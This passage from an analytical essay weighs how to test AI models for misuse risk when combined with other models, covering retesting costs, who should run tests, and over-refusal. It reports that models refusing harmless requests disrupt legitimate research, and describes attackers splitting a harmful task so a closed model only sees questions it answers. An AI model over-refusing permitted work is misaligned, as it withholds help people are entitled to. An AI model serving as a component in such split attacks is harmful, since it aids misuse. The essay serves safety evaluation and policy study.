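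### Why results expire

Any new partner can make a test result out of date. If each of five weak models is tested with each of three strong models, a fourth strong model adds five pairs and a sixth weak model adds three. At 300 examples per pair, that means 1,500 more outputs for the new strong model or 900 for the new weak one.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026. The Next Web reports that the model refused offensive cyber tasks so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish its cyber test. Z.ai released the open-weight model GLM-5.2 in June, and SaferAI found it a few months behind Opus 4.7 and willing to attempt everything. Anyone who had tested Opus 4.7 with the best open-weight partner available in April would have had to repeat the test in June, although Opus hadn't changed.

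An update to a model already in the test can have a similar effect. *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition* reports that attacks using the same pairs of skills and neutral instructions succeeded 4.4% of the time on GPT-5.4 and 48.1% on GPT-5.5. Specialised tools also change, and Cai and colleagues expect tests built around particular tools to go out of date quickly. They recommend measuring more general abilities.

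Testers wouldn't have to repeat the full test after every release because, according to the formula for *P*(*M*), a new model can raise an attacker's chances only if it beats the best existing model on at least one step. They could run the new model on each step separately and repeat the full test only if it scores highest on at least one. This rule would miss a model that works better with a partner than its own scores suggest, so testers would still need to test complete pairs occasionally.

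It is less clear who should do this work. A closed-model developer has the best access, since it has a helpful-only version of its own model and can download any open-weight one. It can also change its service if it finds a problem. But it can't run its competitors' closed models with the safeguards removed, and a bad result could cost it money. An open-weight developer has access only to the public version of a closed model. Some open-weight developers also publish little about safety. For example, The Next Web reports that Z.ai published no safety framework for GLM-5.2.

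An outside institute could also run these tests. SecureBio publishes a dashboard of its test results for models from nine companies over more than three years. It could add a fixed set of partners to its tests and retest the combinations as new models come out, but it would still depend on the companies for access to versions without safeguards.

The Frontier Model Forum writes that "no single entity can manage these intersectional risks independently". That is probably true, but when organizations share responsibility, each can easily leave retesting to the others. It would be sensible for closed-model developers to run the tests, since only they have the unrestricted models, and for an outside institute to choose the partners and decide when to retest.

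### Whether every useful model becomes unsafe

If a model counts as unsafe whenever some combination that includes it can do harm, almost every useful model is unsafe. Jones and colleagues give the example of a model whose only skill is explaining information, such as by summarising a server's logs. An attacker could use it to explain complicated material to a weak model that carries out the attack, but developers could use the same explanations to find and repair flaws. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* similarly notes that knowledge that helps a student rescue a failed experiment, or helps researchers design treatments, could also help someone misuse biology.

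Training models to refuse harmless requests would be a poor response. *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology*, by the biology software company LatchBio, argues that models that refuse too readily already disrupt legitimate research, and quotes a bioengineer who finds daily work with leading models frustrating. Such training might also give little protection, since Kaunismaa and colleagues found that very strict filters on Claude did not reduce what an open-weight model gained from Claude's harmless answers.

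Jones and colleagues reply that developers should weigh a model's benefits against its marginal risk instead of asking whether it could ever contribute to harm. Many existing models can summarise server logs, so one more would add almost nothing to an attacker's abilities, and a test of combinations would show that. A model is likely to add a lot only if it has a skill that attackers can't get elsewhere. Even then, the developer of a closed model can vet users of that skill or monitor their accounts without refusing everyone. The developer of an open-weight model has fewer choices, mainly delaying the release or keeping the skill out of the training data.

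This is a good answer to the claim that the standard would forbid everything, but it leaves a hard judgement to the developer, who usually profits from the release. There is no common unit for comparing faster research with a few more successful attacks. Refusal tests won't settle the matter either. SecureBio's BioTIER has 542 prompts, which experts divided into those a model should refuse and those it should answer, so a model can lose marks for being too strict or too lax. An attacker who splits a task well would send the closed model only the kinds of questions it should answer, and a model with a perfect score would answer them all.
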